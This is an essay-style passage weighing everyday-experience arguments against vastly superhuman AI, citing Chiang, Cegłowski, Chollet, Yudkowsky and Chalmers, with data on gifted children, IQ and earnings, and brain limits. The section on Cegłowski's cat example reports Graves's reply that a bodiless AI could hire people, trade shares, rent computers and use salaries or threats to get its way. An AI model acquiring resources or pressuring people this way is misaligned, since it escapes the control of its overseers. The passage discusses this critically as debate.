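# Arguments from Ordinary Human Experience Against Vastly Superhuman Intelligence

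## The argument from ordinary experience and the claim it opposes

Superintelligence is hypothetical intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it since the 1960s, and it is now central to debates about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading and how dangerous it may become. Some people expect such a machine within decades and think it would transform the world, while others think the whole idea is mistaken.

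Many doubters of superintelligence give reasons that require no knowledge of computers. They point out that very clever people do not run the world, that nobody becomes clever alone, or that each person holds only a sliver of what humanity knows, since most of it is in books, tools and other people's heads. An argument from ordinary experience starts from a familiar fact like one of these and concludes that superintelligence is impossible, unlikely or unimportant. Hardly anyone disputes the facts, but people disagree about whether we can infer anything from them about nonhuman minds.

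### How far above human is "super"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the idea of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This definition doesn't specify how large the gap must be or which humans the machine must outperform. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) required a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

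In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, compare the machine with organisations instead of individuals. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system roughly on a par with the median human, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. A program such as AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but does nothing else, is therefore not an ASI. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could first build an ASI and have it do the job, and no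 machine would ever count as superhuman.

The force of the complaint that no individual, however gifted, can match a civilisation depends on how superintelligence is defined. It is a serious objection if the term means a machine that merely outthinks the cleverest person, since such a machine might still achieve far less than a research field. A machine that met the standard set by Genewein and colleagues would already have outperformed the research field, so the critic has to argue that no machine could meet it. The higher standard also makes the defenders' case harder, because it is harder to reach. Genewein and colleagues also allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes one mind harder to distinguish from a society.

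### Good's argument, and whether it is a trick

The classic case for expecting such a machine comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. He called it an "ultraintelligent machine". His argument of 1965 takes only a few sentences, and in steps it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
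2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Step 3 compresses its reasoning. A machine that is better than people at design can build a machine better than people could build. As Chalmers spells out, the new machine would also be better than the first one, because people were able to build the first one.

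The science fiction writer Ted Chiang attacked this reasoning in *The New Yorker* in 2021. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, he likened it to the ontological argument for the existence of God. In the best-known version, the eleventh-century monk Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive, and argued that God must exist because a being that exists is greater than one that does not. The usual objection is that defining a thing cannot make it exist, and Chiang accuses Good of the same mistake.

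The charge does not fit what Good wrote. Anselm needs his definition to establish existence, because existing is supposed to be part of being greatest. Good's definition doesn't imply that an ultraintelligent machine exists, just as defining a perpetual motion machine doesn't imply that there are any. His steps describe what would happen if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. He believed that somebody would, but he made this a separate forecast. In a sentence included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he called such a machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and he was wrong about the date. He also made testable guesses about the engineering. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that designers would need to understand the human brain or human thought better, and that the first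 such machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

Chalmers explicitly separates the premise that there will be AI more intelligent than any human from the premise that, if there is, there will be superintelligence. He says the first premise "needs independent support" and tries to supply it. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. These arguments support only human-level AI. To go further, he needs a method of building AI that engineers can keep improving. A learning algorithm probably is such a method, but copying brains is not obviously one, since a more faithful copy of a brain is still just that brain. None of these claims follows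 from a definition, and any of them may be false.

Part of Chiang's complaint still holds. Good's definition stipulates skill at designing machines, because it covers *all* intellectual activities. A machine that beat everyone at law, chemistry and chess but designed computers no better than an ordinary engineer would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so his argument would not apply to it. The definition also doesn't guarantee that each generation improves on the last by a worthwhile amount. Good needs a further assumption for that, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

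Chalmers thinks this is the most promising place to attack, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. Even with infinitely many generations, each better than the last, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point, so there would be no explosion. In the version that enthusiasts like to tell, computer speed doubles with every two years of researchers' working time, and the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody can tell from the meaning of "ultraintelligent" which version is closer to the truth.

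Chiang also objected, in the passage that The Mac Observer reproduces, that an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit to how far designers can optimise a system. This is a stronger claim than proponents need. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits, and his argument requires only that a finite number of improvements, such as a hundred, add up to a system well above human level.

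### The critics

Chiang argues mainly against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his conclusion that the idea becomes "less plausible" the more one examines its hidden assumptions. Other critics dispute a wider range of claims.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is the text of a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, gave in Zagreb in October 2016. The talk is funny, and most of its arguments come from daily life. Cegłowski says, for example, that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that the cleverest person he ever met lay around playing video games. People still share the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June of that year.

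In 2017, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, published the essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his site, The Technium. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also mocks "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress.

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that intelligence is a property of a whole situation made up of body, upbringing, tools and culture, and that most of what people credit to brains comes from civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. He replied to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence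 Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works.

The most recent critics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more moderate than Kelly.

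### The missing step

What these writers share is a form of argument. Chollet's remarks about very intelligent people show it clearly:

1. **Observation.** People with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world or solve every outstanding problem.
2. **Bridge premise.** If a better brain does not do this for a person, a far better one would not do it for a machine.
3. **Conclusion.** An AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a smart human does.

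Arguments from ordinary experience depend on a bridge premise, the step from what is true of people to what must be true of any mind. Critics often leave it unstated, and readers tend to focus on the more vivid observation. For example, Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again. That seems right, but it supports a conclusion about AI only if an AI would also be cut off from the knowledge and industry of civilisation, or would depend on that knowledge and industry in the same way the designers do. Perhaps it would, but stating the premise lets readers ask what the evidence for it is.

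Critics and their opponents also conflate three conclusions: that superintelligence cannot exist, that it could exist but would gain little power, and that it could exist and might gain great power but would come slowly.

Kelly comes closest to saying that superintelligence cannot exist, when he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Cegłowski cannot say this, because he grants early in his talk that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He points out that a person who had only ever seen cheetahs might think nothing could go faster, until somebody built a motorcycle. So his cat example can at most show that superior intelligence does not bring control over others. His observation that clever creatures have long childhoods is relevant only to how fast intelligence can develop. Chollet claims an impossibility in his title, but much of his essay defends the claim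 that progress is roughly linear, which is also about speed.

These conclusions require different evidence. To show that superintelligence cannot exist, a critic needs something like a law of nature or a theorem. To argue that intelligence brings little power, a critic could draw on histories of what able people and well-equipped armies have failed to do, which could help to show it. Claims about slowness depend on rates, such as how long experiments take and how fast machines learn.

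The conclusions also count against different opponents, and a defender can accept many everyday observations about the limits of cleverness and still expect superintelligence. Chalmers expects human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, and superintelligence "soon after", meaning within decades. Proof that an AI needs a twenty-year childhood would therefore refute anyone who expects an explosion over a weekend, but it would not refute Chalmers. He also says that an explosion in some practical ability, such as the ability to take over the world, would follow only if that ability rises along with the abilities that improve themselves, and he does not take this for granted. Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

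### Turing on induction

In his paper on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) tried to explain a habit very similar to taking a limit on people for a limit on minds in general. Some people conceded that machines might do many things but insisted that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. They usually gave no reasons, and Turing suspected that they were relying on induction without noticing. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all of them ugly, designed for one narrow purpose, and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines have to be like that. He added that most English children reason the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

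The sample in these cases is large, but it all comes from one place. An English child may have heard thousands of people talk, all of them in England. Turing also explained the error. Many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage capacity of most machines, and digital computers were about to have more. Induction goes wrong when a trait depends on some feature that every member of the sample happens to share and that other cases may lack.

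Human minds are a sample much like the machines Turing wrote about. We can observe billions of them, but all belong to one species, with brains of roughly the same size and speech as a main channel between them. Whether a human limit applies to other minds depends on its cause. A machine need not share a limit that comes from skull size or slow speech. Genewein and colleagues list several ways in which digital systems differ from people, including exact copying, faster processing and direct sharing of what one copy has learned. But a machine will also face limits that come from the world, such as having to wait for a cell culture that takes a month to grow.

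Turing's warning also applies to what the critics have said about machines. In 2016 Cegłowski observed that AI was succeeding by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and he saw no way to improve them except by retraining on more data. Kelly predicted that no single system would do everything better than people do. Both were judging from the machines of their time. By 2026 Genewein and colleagues could list among AI's achievements a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. This does not refute Kelly, but it shows how fast the sample can change. The same objection applies to enthusiasts, since ten years of rapid growth in computing power is also a narrow sample. Good's forecast for the twentieth century should make anyone careful about dates.

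### The chimpanzee comparison

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky proposes a quick test for bridge premises. Anyone who argues that superhuman general intelligence is impossible should explain why the same argument does not show that humans could never far outperform chimpanzees. For example, the fact that the smartest chimpanzees are not building rockets does not imply that no human can walk on the Moon.

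The test replaces people with chimpanzees and superintelligence with people in the critic's argument, then checks whether the observation is still true. If it is, the bridge premise now leads from a true observation to a false conclusion, because humans do outperform chimpanzees by a wide margin. So the premise cannot hold for minds in general. Chollet wrote that the environment always limits an individual intelligence. The same is true of chimpanzees, and that did not keep humans from becoming much more capable. He also suggested that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. That is no doubt true, but if the added trouble always cancelled the gain, human brains would be no better than those of apes.

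This is a good test, and it rules out a surprising number of arguments, but not all of them. Cegłowski's example of Hawking's cat already involves a large gap between species, and the human really does lose. Answering it requires some other fact, such as that people as a species largely decide where cats live and how many there are.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans also cannot show that anyone will build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky says that he is judging only Chollet's arguments, and that a bad argument for a true conclusion is still bad. Kelly's question about the maximum also remains open. A chimpanzee who thought chimpanzees were the cleverest possible creatures would have been wrong, but if intelligence has a maximum, some creature could be at it. Chalmers finds it implausible that the limit falls exactly where humans are. That seems right, but he is also right to call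 it only a judgement of plausibility. The comparison doesn't help predict when superintelligence might arrive either, since evolution took millions of years to get from apes to people.

A critic can also weaken the bridge premise to "Creatures with brains like ours get nowhere without a society." This version is compatible with everything known about chimpanzees and humans, but it no longer applies to a machine whose brain is not like ours.

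Chollet has a better reply, based on his remark that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". If that is right, the gap between a chimpanzee and an astronaut is largely due to cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. The comparison would then be more between two societies than between two brains, and a critic could conclude that a mind gets far ahead only inside a civilisation that already has. Yudkowsky answers that humans developed civilisation themselves, without learning it from aliens. Chimpanzees have had as much time and have not done the same, so something about the human brain must have made the difference. That also seems right, but the chimpanzee comparison cannot settle how much of the gap comes from the brain and how much from accumulated culture.

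## The lives of exceptionally intelligent people

Very intelligent people grow up with much the same schools, books and tools as their neighbours. If they achieve far more, their brains are probably part of the reason, so their lives are some evidence of how much a better brain adds when the culture stays the same. Several critics consider this strong evidence against superintelligence.

The most direct version of this argument is Chollet's remark, in a passage that MIRI reproduces, that people with extremely high IQs neither take over the world nor solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable. He is right that nobody has taken over the world by being clever, but his claim about unsolvable problems is weaker. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered the passage with only three names, von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, all of whom solved problems that had defeated other people. Boaz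 Barak, another computer scientist, agrees with Chollet that individuals who changed history typically had other advantages besides intelligence, and mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent most of his adult life in obscurity.

Chollet also says that exceptional intelligence does not bring "proportionally exceptional" power, but it is hard to know what would count as proportional, because IQ scores rank people against each other rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 160 is four standard deviations above average. That is extremely rare, but it doesn't mean 60 percent more intelligence than average. Researchers can still measure whether people who rank higher achieve more, and have done so for about a century.

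### What became of gifted children

In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began the most famous study of gifted children. Critics of IQ tests point out that he screened and rejected two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, while none of the 1,528 children he accepted won one. According to Nautilus, Alvarez was about ten when he scored too low to get in, and he had a doctorate from the University of Chicago by 25.

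The story is weak evidence. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated Terman's search through 168,000 candidates, allowing for errors in the tests and for the relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. They found that he was unlikely to pick a future winner, mostly because winners are so rare and his minimum score was so high. Two winners among 168,000 candidates is one in 84,000, so 1,528 ordinary candidates would produce roughly 0.02 winners on average. If Terman's children were twenty times as likely to win as the average candidate, they would produce about 0.36, and there would still be a 70 percent chance of no winner. Warne and colleagues partly agree with the critics, since they think that predicting great eminence requires measuring other traits as well as intelligence.

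The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) offers better evidence. Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe a plan to follow more than 6,000 people, in five groups, for fifty years. The researchers found most of them at about age twelve or thirteen, through routine tests in American schools. Children who scored in the top few percent could then take the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for students about five years older. The harder exam can distinguish between very able children, who all get nearly full marks on tests for their own age.

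Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report on more than 2,300 people in the top 1 percent for ability. They divided the participants into quarters by their SAT scores at thirteen and compared their achievements over 25 years later. The top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published scientific or literary work, obtained a patent, or reached the top 5 percent of incomes. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population. Similar differences remained when researchers compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping.

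The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) included 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before turning thirteen. Of these, 44 percent earned doctorates and 15 percent obtained patents, compared with under 2 percent and about 1 percent of the general population. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) covers a second group of 259 equally able children, whom Duke University had identified. By age forty, 37 percent of them had doctorates and 9 percent had patents.

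Some of this success may be circular, because American universities have long used tests like the SAT to choose students, so a high score creates opportunities whatever else it measures. Many of these children also had supportive families and special teaching. But it would be hard to explain all of the differences this way, so the claim that extreme intelligence makes no practical difference looks false.

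The same figures also give Chollet some support. Over half of the SMPY participants in the top 1 in 10,000 did not earn a doctorate, and 85 percent had no patent. The people with the most unusual careers across the two groups include a holder of 43 patents, a lawyer who argued more than ten cases before the US Supreme Court, a deputy assistant to an American president, and a professional poker player. They are impressive, but none has anything like the power people fear a superintelligence would have.

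### Intelligence and pay

Income is a crude measure of influence, but governments record it for almost everyone. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the wage records of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test of cognitive ability, taken at eighteen or nineteen. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. This top 1 percent earned about twice as much as the next 2 percent (Linköping University, 2023).

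Keuschnigg and colleagues expected something like this because they thought family background and the tendency of early success to lead to more success would outweigh ability near the top. The finding fits Chollet's picture well, but they measured how clever the highest earners are, whereas Chollet's claim is about how well the cleverest people do. Even if every genius earned a fortune, most people with fortunes would not be geniuses, because geniuses are so rare.

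The test was also too coarse to identify geniuses. The Swedish army grades each man from 1 to 9, and the middle grades each span half a standard deviation. The top grade includes everyone more than about 1.75 standard deviations above average, or roughly one man in 25, so someone with an IQ of 127 would get the same grade as John von Neumann.

The plateau found in Sweden does not appear in Finland or Norway. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, drew the same graph for Finnish conscripts, using earnings at the same ages. The Swedish and Finnish lines were very similar for the lower 90 percent of earners. Above that, the Swedish line flattened and the Finnish one became steeper, and 29 percent of Finns in the top 1 percent of earners had received the highest grade. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the same steep rise in both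 Finland and Norway, using data on over 350,000 men from each country. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), men with the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners, although some men with high scores earn very little.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that the countries may differ in how they separate wages from investment income, or that some young Swedes who later became rich didn't try hard on the test. Until someone explains the difference, the Swedish plateau is poor evidence for a general rule.

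Another of Terviö's results may matter more to the argument about AI. The Finnish army also asks recruits 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. The combined scores rise with earnings in almost the same way as cognitive test scores do, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.41. IQ tests therefore leave out much of what helps people succeed. A superintelligence, by definition, would be better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including negotiating and organising, so it would not resemble a brilliant mathematician who is hopeless with people. A critic can reply that ambition and confidence are not cognitive abilities. That may be true, but then the question is whether engineers could build machines that pursue goals persistently, and the biographies of clever people don't answer it.

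### Why intelligence seems to matter less among the intelligent

Anyone who has worked in a good laboratory or law firm has probably noticed that the cleverest person there is often not the most successful. We should expect this even if intelligence matters a great deal, because a correlation weakens when it is measured only among cases that differ little from one another, an effect called range restriction. For example, age predicts height very well among children between five and fifteen, but hardly at all among children within a month of their tenth birthday, even though children grow just as fast at ten as the wider comparison would suggest.

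The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that ability and achievement have a correlation of r in the whole population, and measure both in standard deviations. Each extra unit of ability then goes with r extra units of achievement on average. The variance of achievement, which is the square of its standard deviation, has a part due to ability, r², and a part due to everything else, 1 − r². Now look only at a group in which the spread of ability is u times the spread in the whole population. In this group the part due to ability shrinks to r²u², while the part due to everything else is still 1 − r². The new correlation is the square root of ability's share of the total:

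r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.6 and u is 0.3, then r' is 0.18 divided by 0.82, or about 0.22. Ability then accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in achievement within the selected group, compared with 36 percent in the whole population, although an extra unit of ability still corresponds to the same average increase in achievement.

Lubinski and Benbow blame the widespread belief in a threshold on studies that were not equipped to detect differences within the top 1 percent. They say that detecting these differences requires a test hard enough to separate the participants, a large sample, several measures of rare achievement, and enough years for careers to develop.

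Range restriction weakens Chollet's argument in the same way. Humans may differ little in intelligence compared with the full range of possible minds. If so, the link between intelligence and power could look fairly weak among people even if a much greater difference in intelligence would bring enormous power.

But it doesn't follow that a much greater difference would. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the scatter around it is the same everywhere, and we have no data on either beyond the human range. Children between five and fifteen grow about six centimetres a year, but if they kept growing at that rate until forty, they would be over three metres tall. The returns on intelligence could level off in a similar way. We also don't know what value of u to use for humanity as a whole, because nobody has measured the spread of possible minds. So range restriction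 removes a reason to think that superintelligence would achieve little, but gives us no reason to think that it would achieve a lot.

### One brain design

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues from evolutionary biology that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, and it did not run ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky says Einstein also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack.

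Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts and does nothing unless all ten are present, and half the population carries each part. If the parts occur independently, about 1 person in 1,000 has all ten. Natural selection can hardly favour the parts, because nearly everyone who carries one gets no benefit from it. Even someone with all ten would rarely pass the ability on. In a simple model where a child copies one parent at random for each part, and the second parent is an average person, the child gets all ten only about 6 percent of the time. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if its parts become nearly universal one after another, and by then almost everybody has all of them. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine in slightly different sizes.

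This is a strong argument against the idea that geniuses have a different kind of brain. It leaves ample room for differences in how well the shared design works, since thousands of genes could each make a small difference independently, and the SMPY results suggest that such differences have real consequences. It also doesn't establish whether a better design exists. To show that one does, Yudkowsky needs other evidence, such as the gap between humans and chimpanzees, or AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go better than any human. The argument does show that the best human brain is a poor guide to the best possible brain, because all human brains share one recently evolved design.

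Human lives also provide no evidence about some of the advantages a machine might have, since no one, however gifted, has been able to think a thousand times faster than other people or work alongside copies of themselves. Barak agrees with Chollet about individuals but says that simulating even average people in greater numbers and at greater speed would accelerate science.

### How much von Neumann should count

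John von Neumann (1903–1957) contributed to quantum theory, game theory and the design of computers, and many of his colleagues thought he had the quickest mind they had ever met. He advised the American government on nuclear weapons, but he had no more worldly power than many less gifted officials. Yudkowsky says he doesn't see how this is strong evidence against the power of superintelligence. He finds it easy to imagine a world in which von Neumann was no more impressive than he was in ours, but a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster and with every human talent at its maximum, could do extraordinary things.

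Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. As a purely illustrative example, a reader might start out thinking that a vastly superhuman mind is equally likely to gain great power or little. If it would gain little, the reader is 95 percent sure that the cleverest human would have had only ordinary power. If it would gain great power, the reader is still 80 percent sure of this, because the cleverest human is so far below such a mind. After learning that von Neumann, taken here as the cleverest human, had only ordinary power, the reader should believe in the powerful superintelligence with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent, down about four percentage points from 50.

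A reader who shares Chollet's intuitions would use a lower number. If von Neumann had only a 10 percent chance of being so ordinary in a world where a superintelligence would have great power, the same calculation would lower the probability of great power from 50 percent to about 10 percent. So the disagreement is about how steeply power should rise within the human range if intelligence is powerful beyond it. The 80 percent figure seems closer than the 10 percent one, because von Neumann had one body, a working life of a few decades, and a brain of roughly ordinary size, which would have held him back whether or not a superintelligence would be powerful. But this is a judgement, and a figure in between would also be reasonable. Using 40 percent, for example, would give a probability of about 30 percent.

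Adding Newton, Einstein and a few hundred others strengthens the critic's case only if each life is a separate test. If von Neumann had ordinary power because humans share one brain design and each live in one body, then the others had ordinary power for the same reason, and the hundredth genius adds very little to what we learned from the first.

### Cats, emus and a roommate

Cegłowski's examples are about getting one's way with others. In Idle Words, he says he chose Hawking because an AI would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He then imagines Einstein, who was strong enough to grab the cat, but his intelligence would not help him much, and the cat might put up a good fight. Cegłowski says even armies can lose to animals. In the 1930s, Australia sent troops in trucks with machine guns to kill emus to help struggling farmers,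 but the birds scattered and outlasted them.

Matthew Graves answered these examples in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He argued that an AI could hire someone online to put a cat in a carrier. With an internet connection and some money, it could also trade shares, rent computers and employ staff, none of which requires a body. Graves added that Einstein could have trained the cat with rewards, given time, and that people are much easier to influence through words than cats are. Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier. You can also offer a person a salary, make a threat or give an argument.

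This answers the claim that a mind without a body is helpless, but it doesn't establish that an AI could persuade people to do whatever it liked. People can refuse, and they can use language to warn each other. The cat example is a bad model of how people would respond to an AI, because cats can't get expert help or share their suspicions.

Graves's reply about the emus is that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Researchers have developed a way to give male mosquitoes a gene that makes all their offspring male. The sons inherit the gene and also have only sons, so eventually there may be too few females for the species to survive. Graves thinks people could probably exterminate rats too, with an engineered disease, if they didn't worry about the side effects.

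That last claim is a guess, and rats still live in most of the world's cities. It also took people thousands of years to get from clubs to birth control. The history of pest control is therefore much better evidence that superior intelligence can take a long time to prevail than that it never does. Graves expects a machine superhumanly good at science and engineering to take less time. Whether Graves is right depends on how much of the delay came from slow thinking and how much from slow experiments.

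The roommate was undoubtedly clever, but Cegłowski uses him to make a different point, that an intelligent machine might not want to do anything. Graves partly agrees. He says that people don't single-mindedly maximise anything, and that it may be possible to build advanced AI with similarly limited ambitions, which would be safer. But he doesn't expect this to happen by default, because companies can make money from systems that solve a wide range of practical problems and have no similar reason to build one that only plays *World of Warcraft*. This seems to me the weakest of Cegłowski's examples.

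 A company whose expensive model refused to work would retrain it or replace it, and Cegłowski had no such power over his roommate.

### Raising someone else's IQ

Chiang uses IQ to argue against the intelligence explosion. In a passage that The Intrinsic Perspective quotes, he observes that plenty of people have IQs of 130 and a few have IQs of 160, yet none of them has been able to raise the intelligence of someone with an IQ between 70 and 100, or even of an animal. Since nobody can do this supposedly easier task, he suggests, we have little reason to think that a machine could make something smarter than itself. Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, is not really convinced by this argument, though he thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

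Average test scores have risen across whole populations. Terviö mentions that the average test grade of Finnish conscripts rose from 5.05 for men born in 1962 to 5.87 just before the army rescaled its grades in 1996, a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, in little more than a decade. Psychologists disagree about how much such gains reflect real intelligence, and Chollet could fairly say that they came from society and not from any single genius.

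The larger problem is that Chiang's examples all involve changing a living brain. Nobody designed the brain to be easy to modify, and nobody can copy one, alter the copy, and go back to the original if the change makes things worse. Graves makes this point in reply to Cegłowski, who had said he could not become a great neurosurgeon by operating on his own brain. A program that finds a quicker way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, or run a modified copy of itself. People have also had far more success improving computers than improving each other, and already use computer chips to design better chips.

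AI systems are easier to improve than brains, which weakens Chiang's comparison. A trained neural network is like a brain in that no one can simply read it and find the part to adjust to make it cleverer. But engineers can change the training method, train many versions, test them all and keep the best, which no neurosurgeon can do with a patient.

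## The physical limits of a human brain

The human brain has familiar limits. Most people can repeat back only about seven random digits, forget most of what they read, and make more mistakes as they get tired. Even John von Neumann had to sleep and could follow only one line of thought at a time. A critic can argue that the brain is the best general thinking machine nature has produced, and that if it is this limited, physics may not allow a much better one. Defenders of superintelligence conclude instead that a machine free of these limits could go much further than people have. Who is right depends on whether the limits come from neurons or would apply to any computer.

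### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down drastically when the letters are random.

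Slow fingers are not the main cause of this low rate, because people are also slow at taking in information. In one speedcubing event, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. One record holder did it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds managed about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's table also includes rates of 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "ten" is only a rough figure. But it is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion or so bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit. The brain discards nearly all of that information.

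The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that control movement. This is a fair objection to using 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole nervous system, but it matters less for deliberate thought, which seems to be slow partly because people do it one step at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body, which can only be in one place. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people cannot have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

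Bit rate does not measure intelligence, however. A physicist who spends a year finding a one-line equation produces very few bits per second, while a home internet connection carries millions and has no intelligence. A machine that handles 1,000 bits per second is not necessarily a hundred times as intelligent as a person. Speed helps only a system that already does something useful with the information, so Zheng and Meister go too far when they say that machines will excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years."

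### Why a bigger brain is not simply a better one

Our ancestors' brains tripled in size over the last 2.5 million years, and energy may be one reason they did not keep growing. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a resting person burns. The brain also produces about 15 watts of heat inside a well-insulated skull. Another familiar explanation is that a baby with a larger head could not fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.

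Neither heat and energy nor the birth canal seems to be the main obstacle to a larger human brain. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports calculations that heat and energy alone would not limit the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size, because a stronger circulation could feed and cool it. Hofman also doubts that the birth canal sets the limit, since human brains do much of their growing after birth.

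Hofman is more worried about wiring. If each of U units has its own line to every other unit, the network needs U(U − 1) lines. Going from 100 units to 1,000 therefore raises the number of lines from 9,900 to 999,000, about a hundredfold. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting mainly neighbouring regions. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects directly to about a thousand others, and that a signal can travel between any two modules in about two steps. Even so, long-distance wiring fills 9 percent of the brain in a pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 percent in a human. His model predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain twice the size of ours.

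Longer nerve fibres also delay signals. The fastest fibres take between 1 and 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex, and most are slower. Thicker fibres are faster, but *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* reports that speed increases only with the square root of the diameter. Doubling a fibre's thickness therefore makes it only about 40 percent faster but doubles its energy use.

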